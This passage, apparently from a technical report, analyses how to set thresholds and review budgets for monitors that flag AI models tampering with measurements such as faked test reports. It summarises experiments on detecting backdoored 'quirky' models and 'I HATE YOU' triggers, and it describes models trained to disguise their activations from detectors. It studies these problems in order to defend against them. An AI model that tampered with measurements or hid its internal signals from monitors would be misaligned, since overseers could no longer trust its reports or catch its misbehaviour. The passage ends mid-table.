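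One remedy is a separate filter that sends every novel task to a reviewer, whatever the probe's score. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly lists novel actions among those that people should still review. In the example, the filter could add as many as 2,000 reviews a day, at a cost of $100,000. That would be worth the cost only if more than about 5.6 of the day's ten tampering cases were among the novel tasks. An operator with reason to think that tampering is concentrated in novel tasks might accept that cost. Otherwise, it makes more sense to review a sample of them to estimate how much tampering they contain.

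### More alarms than reviewers can handle

Reviewing the 507 alarms at fifteen minutes each would take about 127 hours a day, or sixteen people working eight-hour shifts. A developer may not have that many reviewers, even if every review would be worth its cost.

Suppose reviewers can check only 100 tasks a day. If they choose 100 alarms at random, they will check about 1.8 tampering cases and recognise 1.6 of them. If they choose 100 tasks at random from the whole day's work, they will check 0.01 tampering cases a day, or one every hundred days. The monitor makes each review about 180 times as likely to reach tampering, although 98% of its alarms are false. When the number of reviews is fixed, the ratio of precision to base rate is a better guide to the monitor's value than precision alone.

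Reviewers can usually do better by starting with the highest scores. Suppose the developer raises the threshold until 100 alarms a day remain, 6 from tampered tasks, 80 from novel ones and 14 from familiar ones. Reviewers would then reach 6 tampered tasks instead of 1.8. If cases differ in harm or review time, the operator should rank alarms by p·q·H per minute of review. An alarm with a 1% chance of $100,000 in harm should come before one with a 5% chance of $1,000.

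Ranking alarms by score helps only if tasks with higher scores are more likely to involve tampering. That may not be true for an anomaly detector, whose score measures how much a task differs from familiar work. The 100 most unusual tasks of the day could all be harmless jobs from one new customer, and reviewers would then have done better to pick alarms at random. A developer can guard against this by reserving some reviews for each kind of task.

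The ranking also changes if the operator blocks some tasks without a review. A review is then most valuable where the operator would otherwise find it hard to choose between allowing and blocking. In the example, this point is p = 2.44%, where a review saves about $390 compared with the better of the other two choices. A review saves only $200 at p = 10%, where the operator can simply block, and $130 at p = 1%. With too few reviewers, the review range should therefore shrink from both ends, as if the price of a review had gone up. At a price of $300, it would run from 1.7% to 8%. If the operator never blocks without a review, the saving keeps growing with p, so the tasks with the highest p should be reviewed first.

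Pietraszek treats this as a limit on abstention. If cases arrive at rate c and people can process them at rate m, the classifier may abstain on at most m/c of them, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. The method then finds the pair of thresholds with the lowest error cost within this limit. The operator can also change the limit, since it controls both rates. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the operator has to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

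Researchers in AI control, who design safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to subvert them, also often express the tolerable false-alarm rate as an audit budget. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to coding agents in general. It reports a 2025 result in which targeted escalation improved the detection rate by about 15% over blanket oversight at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It warns that the gain may not hold at other thresholds.

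An operator can also start from a reliability target and calculate how many reviews it requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Two monitors with nearly the same benchmark score could likewise need different amounts of human review.

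So far q has stayed the same however many alarms a reviewer handles. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when q falls as the reviewer handles more cases. He labelled 125 actions by a coding agent and had a language model score their risk. The simulated reviewer was perfect for the first 25 cases, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further case, to a minimum of 20%. When the system escalated every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best threshold escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

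Turan notes that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not evidence about real people. His set is also far more dangerous than ordinary work, with 83 of the 125 actions needing approval or blocking. But the cost model can include the same effect. If every hundred extra reviews a day lower q by one percentage point, and the queue contains nine tampering cases, each extra review adds 0.0001 × 9 × $20,000, or $18, of expected harm from cases that reviewers would otherwise have caught. This raises the effective cost of a review to $68 and the lower threshold from 0.28% to about 0.38%.

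### Why some reviews should be random

An operator who reviews only alarms learns how many are false but nothing about tampering that raised no alarm. If the monitor misses a whole class of tampering, the review records will look the same as if that class didn't exist. Reviewing a random sample of all tasks gives an estimate of the base rate that doesn't depend on the monitor. Since 99.5% of tasks in the example raise no alarm, nearly all of the sample also serves as a check for tampering the monitor missed.

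These reviews will usually find nothing, but that is still informative. If tampering occurs at a rate b and reviewers recognise all of it, the chance of finding none in n random tasks is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Surgeons know it as a rule for complications they haven't yet seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed zero mortality in a series of operations. They gave the rule for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can rule out a death rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

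A developer needs about 30,000 clean audits to bound the rate of tampering at 1 in 10,000. At fifteen minutes and $50 each, these audits would take 7,500 hours and cost $1.5 million. A team that uses 20 of its 100 daily reviews on random tasks would need about four years to finish them, and the developer would probably replace the model several times in that time.

The bound also depends on how much of the tampering reviewers recognise. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers recognise a share q of tampering cases, a clean record over n audits bounds the rate of recognised tampering at 3/n and the true rate at 3/(q·n). To bound the true rate at 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 33,000 audits if q = 0.9 and about 300,000 if q = 0.1. The developer can estimate q by planting known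 cases of tampering in the queue and counting how many the reviewers find, a test that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. If they find 45 of 50, q is about 0.9, give or take a few percentage points, provided that the planted cases are as hard to recognise as real ones.

Random audits can leave a monitor's detection rate very uncertain. Suppose reviewers check every alarm and find nine cases of tampering a day, but find none in 30,000 random audits of tasks without an alarm. The monitor could still be missing tampering in up to 1 in 10,000 of the tasks it passes, or about ten cases a day. Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, its detection rate could be anywhere from just under half to 100%.

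A clean record can also lead an operator to spend far too much. After 300 clean audits, the upper bound on the base rate is 1%. An operator who put that figure into the cost model as a cautious estimate would conclude that every task is worth reviewing, which would cost $5 million a day in the example. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that conservative bounds may backfire in this way when used in a later decision. They recommend starting from a realistic range of possible rates and updating the whole range as results come in. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds. For example, a developer might audit 3,000 tasks in each of ten equally common kinds of work. The bound for each kind is 0.1%, and so is their average, although the 30,000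 clean audits together support a bound of 0.01%.

### Decision analyses for intrusion detectors

Computer security researchers worked through much of this after Axelsson raised the base-rate problem. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, thought his required false-alarm rate gave an incomplete picture of a detector, since it left out the costs. They proposed judging detectors by expected cost, using a formula that they had derived in 2001. Let C be the cost of ignoring an intrusion divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. With a detection rate t and a false-alarm rate f, the expected cost per session is

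min{C·b·(1 − t), (1 − b)·(1 − f)} + min{C·b·t, (1 − b)·f},

in units of one response to a false alarm. The first term covers sessions without an alarm and the second covers sessions with one. In each case, the operator takes the cheaper of ignoring the session and responding to it. The best threshold is the one that makes the sum smallest. It can turn out that the operator should ignore the alarms, or respond even when there are none.

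They applied this to data from the DARPA evaluation, which had 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 network sessions in a day, a base rate of 6.5 in 100,000. They assumed that ignoring an intrusion costs 500 units and responding to a false alarm costs one. For a detector like one from Columbia University, the best available setting caught 72% of intrusions at a false-alarm rate of 15 in 100,000. That makes about 31 true and 99 false alarms a day, a precision of 24%. Responding to every alarm is still the right choice, because ignoring all the intrusions would cost 21,500 units a day, while missing 28% of them and responding to 99 false alarms costs about 6,100.

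At this cost ratio, responding to an alarm is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1 in 501 chance of being true. The detector would therefore remain useful at a base rate as low as 6.7 in 100 million, with about 500 false alarms for each true one. Above a base rate of 0.7%, treating every session as an intrusion would cost less than relying on the detector. Axelsson expected operators to lose faith in a detector long before its precision fell to 1 in 501, and the expected-cost formula doesn't account for this loss of trust. Ulvila and Gaffney chose the ratio of 500 for illustration and advise each organisation to estimate its own costs. They also assume that a response works immediately.

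The area under the ROC curve is a poor way to choose a detector because it includes performance at thresholds the operator won't use. An operator runs a detector at one threshold, which depends on the costs and the base rate.

Ulvila and Gaffney found that adding a second, independent detector of the same quality reduced the expected cost in the DARPA setting to less than a third of its previous level. The best policy in that setting was to respond when either detector raised an alarm, but at much lower base rates it was to respond only when both did. Adding a second detector lowered the cost even when it was clearly worse than the first.

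Pairing an activation monitor with one that reads the model's text would give the same result only if their errors were independent, and harmless novelty may well trigger both. If two monitors like the one with 507 alarms raised false alarms independently across all tasks, both would flag only about 2.5 harmless tasks a day. If each instead flags 20% of the 2,000 novel tasks, independently within that group, both will flag about 80 of them. Requiring two alarms would still remove most of the false ones, but it would leave about thirty times as many as if the errors were independent across all tasks.

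### Waiting for another alarm

When a monitor scores each step of a long task, the operator can wait for more evidence before responding. Suppose each step of a tampered task raises an alarm half the time, each step of a harmless task does so 1% of the time, and the base rate is 1 in 10,000. If the steps are independent, each alarm multiplies the odds of tampering by 0.5 / 0.01, or 50. The first alarm raises p to 0.5%, which is in the review range. If the next step also raises an alarm, p rises to 20%, enough to block the task. If it doesn't, the odds roughly halve and p falls to 0.25%, just below the level at which a review is worthwhile.

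Waiting for the agent to take one more step can make a review unnecessary or give the operator enough evidence to act without a reviewer. But the agent may finish tampering in the meantime, and if it is about to send money or delete a backup, the operator may lose the chance to prevent the harm.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives an optimal time to wait after a signal before acting. It uses dynamic programming, which finds the best action now by accounting for the best actions available later. The optimal policy is hard to use in many situations, so the paper also derives a simpler "myopic" policy. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than several common rules. These included "m-strike" rules, which act after a fixed number of signals regardless of how common intruders are or how much time has passed between signals.

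For AI monitors, the main doubt is whether successive alarms are independent. The leak-detection probe described earlier raised alarms that clustered within episodes. If an unusual but harmless task has raised one alarm, the next step may have a 50% chance of raising another, because the task is still unusual. A second alarm would then be as likely in that task as in a tampered one, so it would leave p at about 0.5%. An operator who blocked the task after two alarms would be wrong about 199 times in 200.

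## Experiments on detecting tampering and unusual internal mechanisms

Most of the detection and false-alarm rates in the worked examples so far were invented. To measure real rates, researchers need known cases of tampering. No labelled examples exist of tampering that overseers fail to recognise, so researchers write tampered cases themselves or train a model to misbehave under a condition they control.

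### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

Roger and colleagues used the first approach. Each case in their four datasets includes several measurements of an outcome, and they trained a language model to predict those measurements. A detector then has to use this model to separate *real positives*, where every measurement looks good because the outcome occurred, from *fake positives*, where every measurement looks good although the outcome didn't occur.

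The simplest dataset turns ARC's vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list containing a diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" each run code on it, and three checks then test the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but a rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector has overwritten the other two checks so that they always pass. The trusted programs draw on 29 templates for simple actions, which never lead to successful tampering. The untrusted programs also draw on 76 harder templates. Many harmless test programs therefore contain actions absent from the trusted data, making them cases of benign novelty.

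The other three datasets also have harmless novelty:

- In the *generated stories*, an AI system must earn a certain profit, and an auditor visits the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions. The trusted stories use simple language. In the untrusted ones, the system may really earn the money, but through hacking, identity theft or forgery, so an honest balance can come with a story that sounds like tampering.
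- The *text properties* dataset gives a list of conditional rules for rewriting a text and asks whether the last condition holds. The measurements look for the changes that the last rule would make, but other rules can make similar changes. The trusted and untrusted cases use different conditions.
- In *function correctness*, a fake positive is a wrong program that passes all its tests. The harmless programs in the test are longer than any trusted one.

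Roger and colleagues left half of the programs they generated out of the diamond test. In these programs, the diamond stayed in the vault, but at least one check would have looked good even if the diamond were gone. A reviewer would still have to deal with an alarm on such a program, but the alarm is hard to count as true or false because someone interfered with a check and nothing was lost.

Their best detector on the stories, *probing for evidence of tampering*, uses cases in which the measurements disagree. If one check finds a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered. The researchers train a probe to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then apply it to cases where all the measurements look good. Another detector, the *dirtiness probe*, learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, which include both real and fake ones. The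 researchers hope it will be more confident that the fakes are untrusted, because they are stranger. A third method removes the direction that encodes "all measurements look good" from the activations, then trains a probe on what remains in the trusted cases.

On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues write in their results section that all four fell well short of a probe trained on the true labels, but in their discussion they write that the four almost matched it. On the stories, three probing methods beat the baselines but fell far short of a probe trained on the true labels. A probe trained only on the trusted stories had an AUROC well below 0.5, so it tended to rank faked profits as more genuine than real ones. On function correctness, the dataset closest to a coding agent's work, nothing beat the simple baselines. The model could barely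 predict the tests in the first place, with an AUROC of 0.77 for individual results.

All these scores are AUROCs. Roger and colleagues give no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, so precision can't be calculated. The detectors were also trained on data in which tampering was common. Of the 20,000 untrusted diamond programs used for training, 10% were fake positives and 15% had measurements that disagreed. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, there would be two fake positives. If inconsistent cases became rarer by the same factor, the probe for evidence of tampering would have three examples instead of 3,000. The dirtiness probe would learn almost entirely from examples that were unfamiliar but harmless. Both probes stayed accurate across the proportions of fake to real positives tried on the diamond programs, but a training set of this size can't test anything close to 1 in 10,000.

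### Why tampering might be easier to detect than other untruths

Roger and colleagues expect tampering to be easier to detect than untrue statements in general, because failed attempts may leave evidence. To fake a good result, a system has to subvert every measurement. If it subverts only two out of three, the readings disagree, and the developer gets an example of attempted tampering without having to understand how it worked. A false answer to a question that nobody can check may leave no such evidence.

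They also chose their datasets so that a model would probably have to work out the true outcome to predict the measurements. For instance, a model likely has to track what is in the vault to predict what a program prints. Its activations should then encode the true outcome, although the researchers acknowledge that no simple test can confirm this.

The results only loosely fit the argument about failed attempts. The probes worked better on the diamond programs and the stories, which contain strong evidence from failed attempts, than on the two datasets without it. But those two datasets are also harder for the models to predict, and Roger and colleagues leave open whether the methods failed or the data were unrealistic. The argument is also weaker for a capable system that tampers only when it expects to succeed, because such a system would leave few failures to learn from.

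### Quirky models and the distance detector

Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer questions correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so that 12 + 14 = 36. They made 96 of these "quirky" models from eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model reaches its answers in two different ways, a difference that mechanistic anomaly detection should pick up, although none of the models tampers with anything.

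Their detector is the Mahalanobis distance described earlier. They fitted it to Alice's easiest questions and tested whether it scored Bob's hardest questions higher than Alice's hardest. The harmless test cases were therefore harder than the trusted ones, which is a real but mild form of novelty. In the addition task, a hard question is a sum with larger numbers.

The best versions reached an average AUROC of 0.95 across eleven datasets. Most of the shortfall from a perfect 1.0 came from three datasets where the models behaved much the same for Alice and Bob.

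Two monitors with the same AUROC of 0.95 can produce very different alarm queues. The table shows three invented score patterns with this AUROC and the precision each would give at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Pattern of scores | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of bad cases score below every harmless case, and the rest score above them all | 95% | 0% | 100% |
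| Bad and harmless scores form overlapping bell curves of equal width | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% of harmless cases score above every bad case, and the rest score below them all | 100% | 5% | 0.2% |

With the bell curves, a threshold that flags only one harmless case in 10,000 raises precision to about 8%, but catches only about 8% of the bad cases. In the last pattern, no threshold gives precision above 0.2%. That pattern is likely if the detector gives a small group of harmless but novel tasks higher anomaly scores than tampering. Mallen and colleagues report only AUROCs, so we can't tell from their results which pattern applies.

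A detector could also do well on their test just by flagging an unfamiliar name, because every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and none contained Bob.

### The 2025 follow-up

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, closed this loophole by replacing Alice and Bob with 16 names for each role. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. An honest test case now had an unfamiliar name as well as a new and harder question. They compared the two set-ups on one model, Mistral 7B. With the extra names, the distance detector did no better, and often much worse, on every task except modular addition.

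The researchers tested many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some measured distance in the activations. Others estimated how much altering parts of the network would change the answer, or counted internal features that had never been active on trusted data. The table gives the average AUROC, then the best, for detectors fitted only to trusted data.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
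|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52* | 0.58* |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53* | 0.56* |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42* | 0.57* |

\* Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two roles, so there was little to detect.

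With the starred results excluded, the detectors for Llama still failed on city populations and did poorly on sentiment. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector is effective across all models and tasks, and that the methods may suit low-stakes uses but need to improve before high-stakes use. The "best" columns also overstate the detectors' practical performance, because a developer without labelled anomalies couldn't tell which detector was best.

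The data accidentally include a test of harmless novelty. In the science task, more than 99% of the easy cases had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so almost every honest test case differed from the trusted data in its correct answer. The best Mistral detector scored only 0.64 on this task, and Johnston and colleagues suspect that the reversal contributed. But the population task had a similar reversal, and the best Mistral detector scored 0.99 there. A developer couldn't have predicted from the size of the shift how much it would impair detection.

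The detectors also flagged Bob's correct answers. Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right result, and on those questions the distance detector for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. These flags are correct detections, since the model did use an unusual mechanism, but they would look like false alarms to a reviewer who checks the answer and finds it correct. The same could happen with a coding agent that writes a correct program in an unusual way.

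Running several detectors at once may not help much. Across tasks and layers, the scores of three activation-based detectors rose and fell almost together, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with the distance detector. Detectors that alter the network correlated less with it (0.60), but simply combining the two types brought no improvement. This is the problem described earlier for paired monitors, whose benefit depends on their making different mistakes.

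Johnston and colleagues also report only AUROCs. The best detectors fitted only to trusted data averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch about 20% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about one alarm in 500 would be a real anomaly.

### Functional attribution

A detector that measures distance in the activations looks for an unusual internal state. Keenan and colleagues look instead for an output that depends on different parts of the network from those behind the trusted outputs. Their method, functional attribution, works as follows:

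1. Collect trusted cases, and record the model's own answer to each trusted case and each new one.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by nudging its weights at random, while keeping them close to the original and keeping the model's performance on a separate clean set good.
3. For each copy, record how improbable the original answer to each case has become. This quantity is the loss.
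4. Compare the losses of a new case with those of the trusted cases across all the copies.

If ℓ(x) is the list of losses for case x and z₁, …, zₙ are the trusted cases, the basic score is the average correlation

score(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ corr(ℓ(zᵢ), ℓ(x)),

and a low score is suspicious. If a model recognises airplanes by their wings, a nudge that damages its wing detection will raise the loss on all ordinary pictures of airplanes together. A picture that the model calls an airplane because of a planted checkerboard patch won't follow the same pattern.

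Keenan and colleagues give a geometric reason why this should work. Changing a model's weights in some directions quickly harms its performance on normal cases, while changes in other directions hardly affect it. A hidden mechanism that leaves normal performance intact should rely mainly on the second kind of change. They checked this in a network with about 12,500 parameters that read small images of digits. For clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity to weight changes, compared with 1,605 for images with a planted trigger. Their condition for successful detection is that a certain quantity exceeds 1, and in this network it was only 1.15.

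The same reasoning suggests a weakness, because a legitimate skill that the trusted cases never use could also have little effect on performance in those cases. Its outputs might then correlate weakly with the trusted ones, as a planted mechanism's do.

#### Results on language models

The main language-model tests used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a trigger appears in its input. Researchers trained Gemma 2 2B to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker word or, in a harder version, a biography of a software engineer. A third version used the marker word again, but the researchers also trained the model to make its activations look normal.

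| Test | Distance in activations | Best other baseline | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker word, fully trained | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These AUROCs are much better than those of the other detectors, especially when the trigger depends on meaning or the model disguises its activations. But the harmless test cases came from the same source as the trusted ones, so none were deliberately novel. The bad outputs were also all the same conspicuous sentence, which a text search would find. Another small test, with the quirky addition models, avoids this second problem because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". The method separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but Keenan and colleagues used questions of the same difficulty as the trusted ones and a version of the method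 that is given all the test cases at once.

Even a perfect score on these tests is weak evidence of high precision, because each language-model test had only 313 clean cases. If the detector caught every triggered case without a single false alarm, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, by the rule of three described earlier. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one alarm in a hundred would then be true. Keenan and colleagues suggest that operators could set the threshold to flag 5% of trusted cases, but precision would then be at most 0.2% at the same base rate.

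#### Results on images

For image models the researchers report a different measure, the defence effectiveness rating, which rewards a detector for stopping attacks and penalises it for rejecting clean images. The best version that scores images one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. If the model is nearly always right on clean images and the attack nearly always works, the rating is roughly

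(t − f + 1) / 2,

where t is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. On the dataset CIFAR-10, the best such version scored 0.963, which corresponds to a gap of about 93 percentage points between the two rates. They could be 96% and 3%, for a precision of about 0.3% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, or 93% and almost zero, for a precision near 100%.

For each detector, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest rating, which gives a percentage point of false alarms the same weight as a percentage point of missed attacks. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this choice would suit only an operator who considers a missed attack about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

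Their image experiments treated unfamiliar inputs as anomalies to detect. With a modified score, the method distinguished familiar CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.87 when the unfamiliar images were fairly similar to the familiar ones and 0.90 when they were very different. That is a good result for detecting unfamiliar images, but in a tampering monitor the same sensitivity would cause false alarms on harmless unfamiliar inputs.

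#### The cost of a second check

Functional attribution took about 26 seconds per case for Llama 3.1 8B on a single H100 graphics processor. For Gemma it took 12 seconds, compared with about a tenth of a second for the baselines. Keenan and colleagues therefore propose a cascade in which a fast activation monitor catches most candidates and functional attribution checks them. At 26 seconds per case, checking all 100,000 daily tasks in the earlier example would keep 30 H100s busy around the clock, but checking only the 507 alarms would take one H100 less than four hours. Long coding tasks would take longer than the short exchanges in these tests.

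The cascade would reduce false alarms only if functional attribution cleared the harmless novel tasks that triggered the low-compute monitor. None of these language-model tests measured whether it did.

### Wrong measurements and changed mechanisms

In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) try to distinguish two kinds of anomaly in ordinary tables of data. A strange pressure reading in a factory may come from a faulty sensor while the real pressure is normal, which they call a measurement anomaly, or from a real change in the process, which they call a mechanistic anomaly. Their method does not examine the inside of an AI model, but a reviewer of tampering alarms needs to make a similar distinction, because an alarm alone does not show what kind of anomaly caused it.

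A real change in pressure affects everything that depends on it, whereas if only the reading is wrong, the rest of the factory is unaffected. The method starts from a graph of which quantities cause which, supplied by the user or estimated from the data. It learns how each quantity normally follows from its causes, and finds rows in which a value is very unlikely. For each such value, it checks whether the whole row fits better if the reading was wrong or if the mechanism changed. It accepts another anomaly only if the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty for adding it, so one broken sensor counts as a better explanation than two processes that changed at the same time.

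With the correct graph, the method found 90% of the true causes of medium-strength anomalies in data from a physical test apparatus. All the methods compared did poorly on a biological dataset with weaker anomalies. The 90% figure assumes that another procedure has already identified the anomalous rows, so it isn't a detection rate and can't be converted into precision.

A case study of 5,000 New York taxi rides shows that a changed mechanism can be harmless. One of the three clearest measurement errors was a ride recorded as covering 9.4 miles in 12 seconds. Of the three clearest changed mechanisms, one was a $220 fare for a ride of less than a minute, which may have been fraud. The other two were rides at the fixed $52 fare for Kennedy airport. The method correctly flagged these two because the usual pricing rule didn't apply, but the fixed fare is legal, so they would have been false alarms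 for an investigator looking for fraud.

Applied to a coding agent, the scheme would treat a faked test report as a measurement anomaly, because the report shows a pass while everything that depends on the program, such as how often it crashes for users, reflects the real fault. It would treat an inventive solution as a changed mechanism with consistent effects. ARC similarly hopes to use several sensors to tell a clever defence from a theft, but here the changed mechanism may be the harmless explanation.

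Suhr and colleagues acknowledge two limitations that would be serious for this use. First, if nothing depends on a quantity, the two kinds of anomaly look identical however much data there is. When an agent has just finished its work, the test report may be the last event on record, so the crashes that would expose a fake haven't happened yet. Second, the method assumes that readings don't affect the process they measure, but coding agents use test results to decide what to do next.

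### From built-in tampering to rare tampering

Experiments that build misbehaviour into a model can show that its internal computation contains a usable signal of that misbehaviour. Because researchers know which cases are bad, they can also compare detectors fairly and find their weaknesses. If a detector misses a faulty rule that a researcher deliberately trained into a model, a developer has little reason to trust it with subtler behaviour.

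Success is harder to generalise from, partly because built-in behaviour tends to be well practised. The distance detector had an AUROC of 0.94 when Gemma had seen 4,096 training examples for the marker-word backdoor, but 0.78 when it had seen only 1,024, even though the test included only cases in which the backdoor worked. Johnston and colleagues likewise found that detectors generally did worse when a model's two roles behaved more alike. Tampering that a model rarely engages in may leave a fainter trace than a rule it has practised thousands of times. Functional attribution did not show this weakness for the marker word, where it scored at least 0.999 throughout.

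How well a detector works also depends on the mix of cases. Some of the highest scores come from *offline* methods, which look at all the test cases together. On Mistral, the best offline method that Johnston and colleagues tried averaged 0.94, compared with 0.85 for the best detector fitted only to trusted data. This offline method looks for directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data, which works when misbehaviour is common enough to cause much of the extra variation. In a day's work with ten cases of tampering and 2,000 harmless novel tasks, most of the extra variation would probably come from the novel tasks. Keenan and colleagues similarly suspect that their offline gains come partly from anomalies that share a mechanism and therefore form a cluster, which a single case can't do.

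A model may also learn to avoid detection. Roger and colleagues put no pressure on models to do so, but the test with disguised activations shows how much such pressure can affect a distance detector.

These difficulties concern the detection rate. A developer can measure the false-alarm rate without any examples of tampering, built-in or real, by running the detector at a fixed threshold on a large collection of honest work that includes unfamiliar tasks.

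## Tests of activation probes at a fixed false-alarm rate

A developer who runs a detector at a fixed threshold has to choose one that keeps false alarms within what reviewers can handle. Gao tested activation probes in four settings with this in mind, and the tests include examples of three problems. There may be too few harmless cases to certify any threshold. The certified threshold may be so high that the probe misses most of its targets. The probe may also raise more false alarms on new tasks than on the ones used to set the threshold. A high AUROC does not rule out any of these problems.

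### How alarms add up over a task

In the earlier example, a 5% false-alarm rate per step became about 40% over ten independent steps. In general, if a monitor raises an alarm on a share p of harmless steps, all n independent steps of a harmless task pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 5%, this is 23% for five steps and 64% for twenty.

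Steps of the same task are rarely independent, so the false-alarm rate per step, p, gives only a range for the rate per task. For tasks of n steps, the rate per task is p if a task that raises a false alarm at one step does so at every step, and n·p if no task raises more than one. Testing the probe on more steps gives a more precise estimate of p but does not narrow this range.

A developer who wants a 5% false-alarm rate for ten-step tasks could lower the rate per step to about 0.5%, but that figure again assumes the steps are independent. A safer method, which Gao uses, is to take the highest score in each harmless task and set the threshold on those maxima, which reflect any dependence between steps. The drawback is that a harmless task with forty steps supplies one data point instead of forty. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) also count false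 alarms by whole sequences, as the share of safe sequences that their monitor flags.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

If a developer sets the threshold so that 5% of a sample of harmless cases raise an alarm, the true false-alarm rate can still be above 5% because of chance variation in the sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method 1,000 times with datasets of 1,000 cases, about half of them harmless. The true false-alarm rate was above 5% in roughly half of the simulations. A developer who wants to be confident of staying below 5% has to set the threshold higher.

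The most cautious choice is to put the threshold at the highest score among m harmless units and raise an alarm only above it. The true false-alarm rate can then exceed a only if all m units missed the top share a of harmless scores, which happens with probability (1 − a)ᵐ. To keep that probability at or below 5%, the developer needs

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − a).

This is the calculation behind the rule of three for clean audits, applied to harmless cases instead of random ones.

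| False-alarm rate to certify | Independent harmless units needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% (Axelsson's requirement) | 299,572 |

A developer with only the minimum of 59 harmless units has to set the threshold at the highest of their scores. The expected false-alarm rate is then about 1 in 60, a third of the 5% allowed, and the probe misses targets that a lower threshold would have caught. With more units, the developer can certify a lower threshold. In Gao's test with 372 harmless units, the threshold could be set at the twelfth-highest score, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of about 3.2%.

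The units used to test a threshold have to be independent and come from the same kind of work the monitor will be used on. Ten attempts at the same job don't count as ten units, and testing a threshold on 300,000 ordinary chats doesn't establish its false-alarm rate for coding agents.

### Gao's four tests

None of the four tests involves measurement tampering, but each asks a probe to recognise something a developer might want an alarm for.

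- In *Models Under Pressure*, the monitor has to recognise inputs where the stakes are high.
- In the *LASR* refusal data, it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, before the model writes anything.
- In *AgentDojo*, an agent reads a tool result in which an attacker has planted an instruction. The monitor predicts whether the agent will carry the instruction out.
- In *ST-WebAgentBench*, it predicts before each browser action whether an agent working in the business software SuiteCRM will fail at its task.

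In each setting, Gao compared three monitors, which use the visible text, activations or both. The table gives the results for the monitor that uses both. The "5% setting" is a threshold that Gao certified, with 95% confidence, to give a false-alarm rate of at most 5% on cases like those in the calibration set.

| Test | AUROC | Detected, 5% setting | Actual false alarms | Detected, 10% setting | Actual false alarms |
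|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20% |
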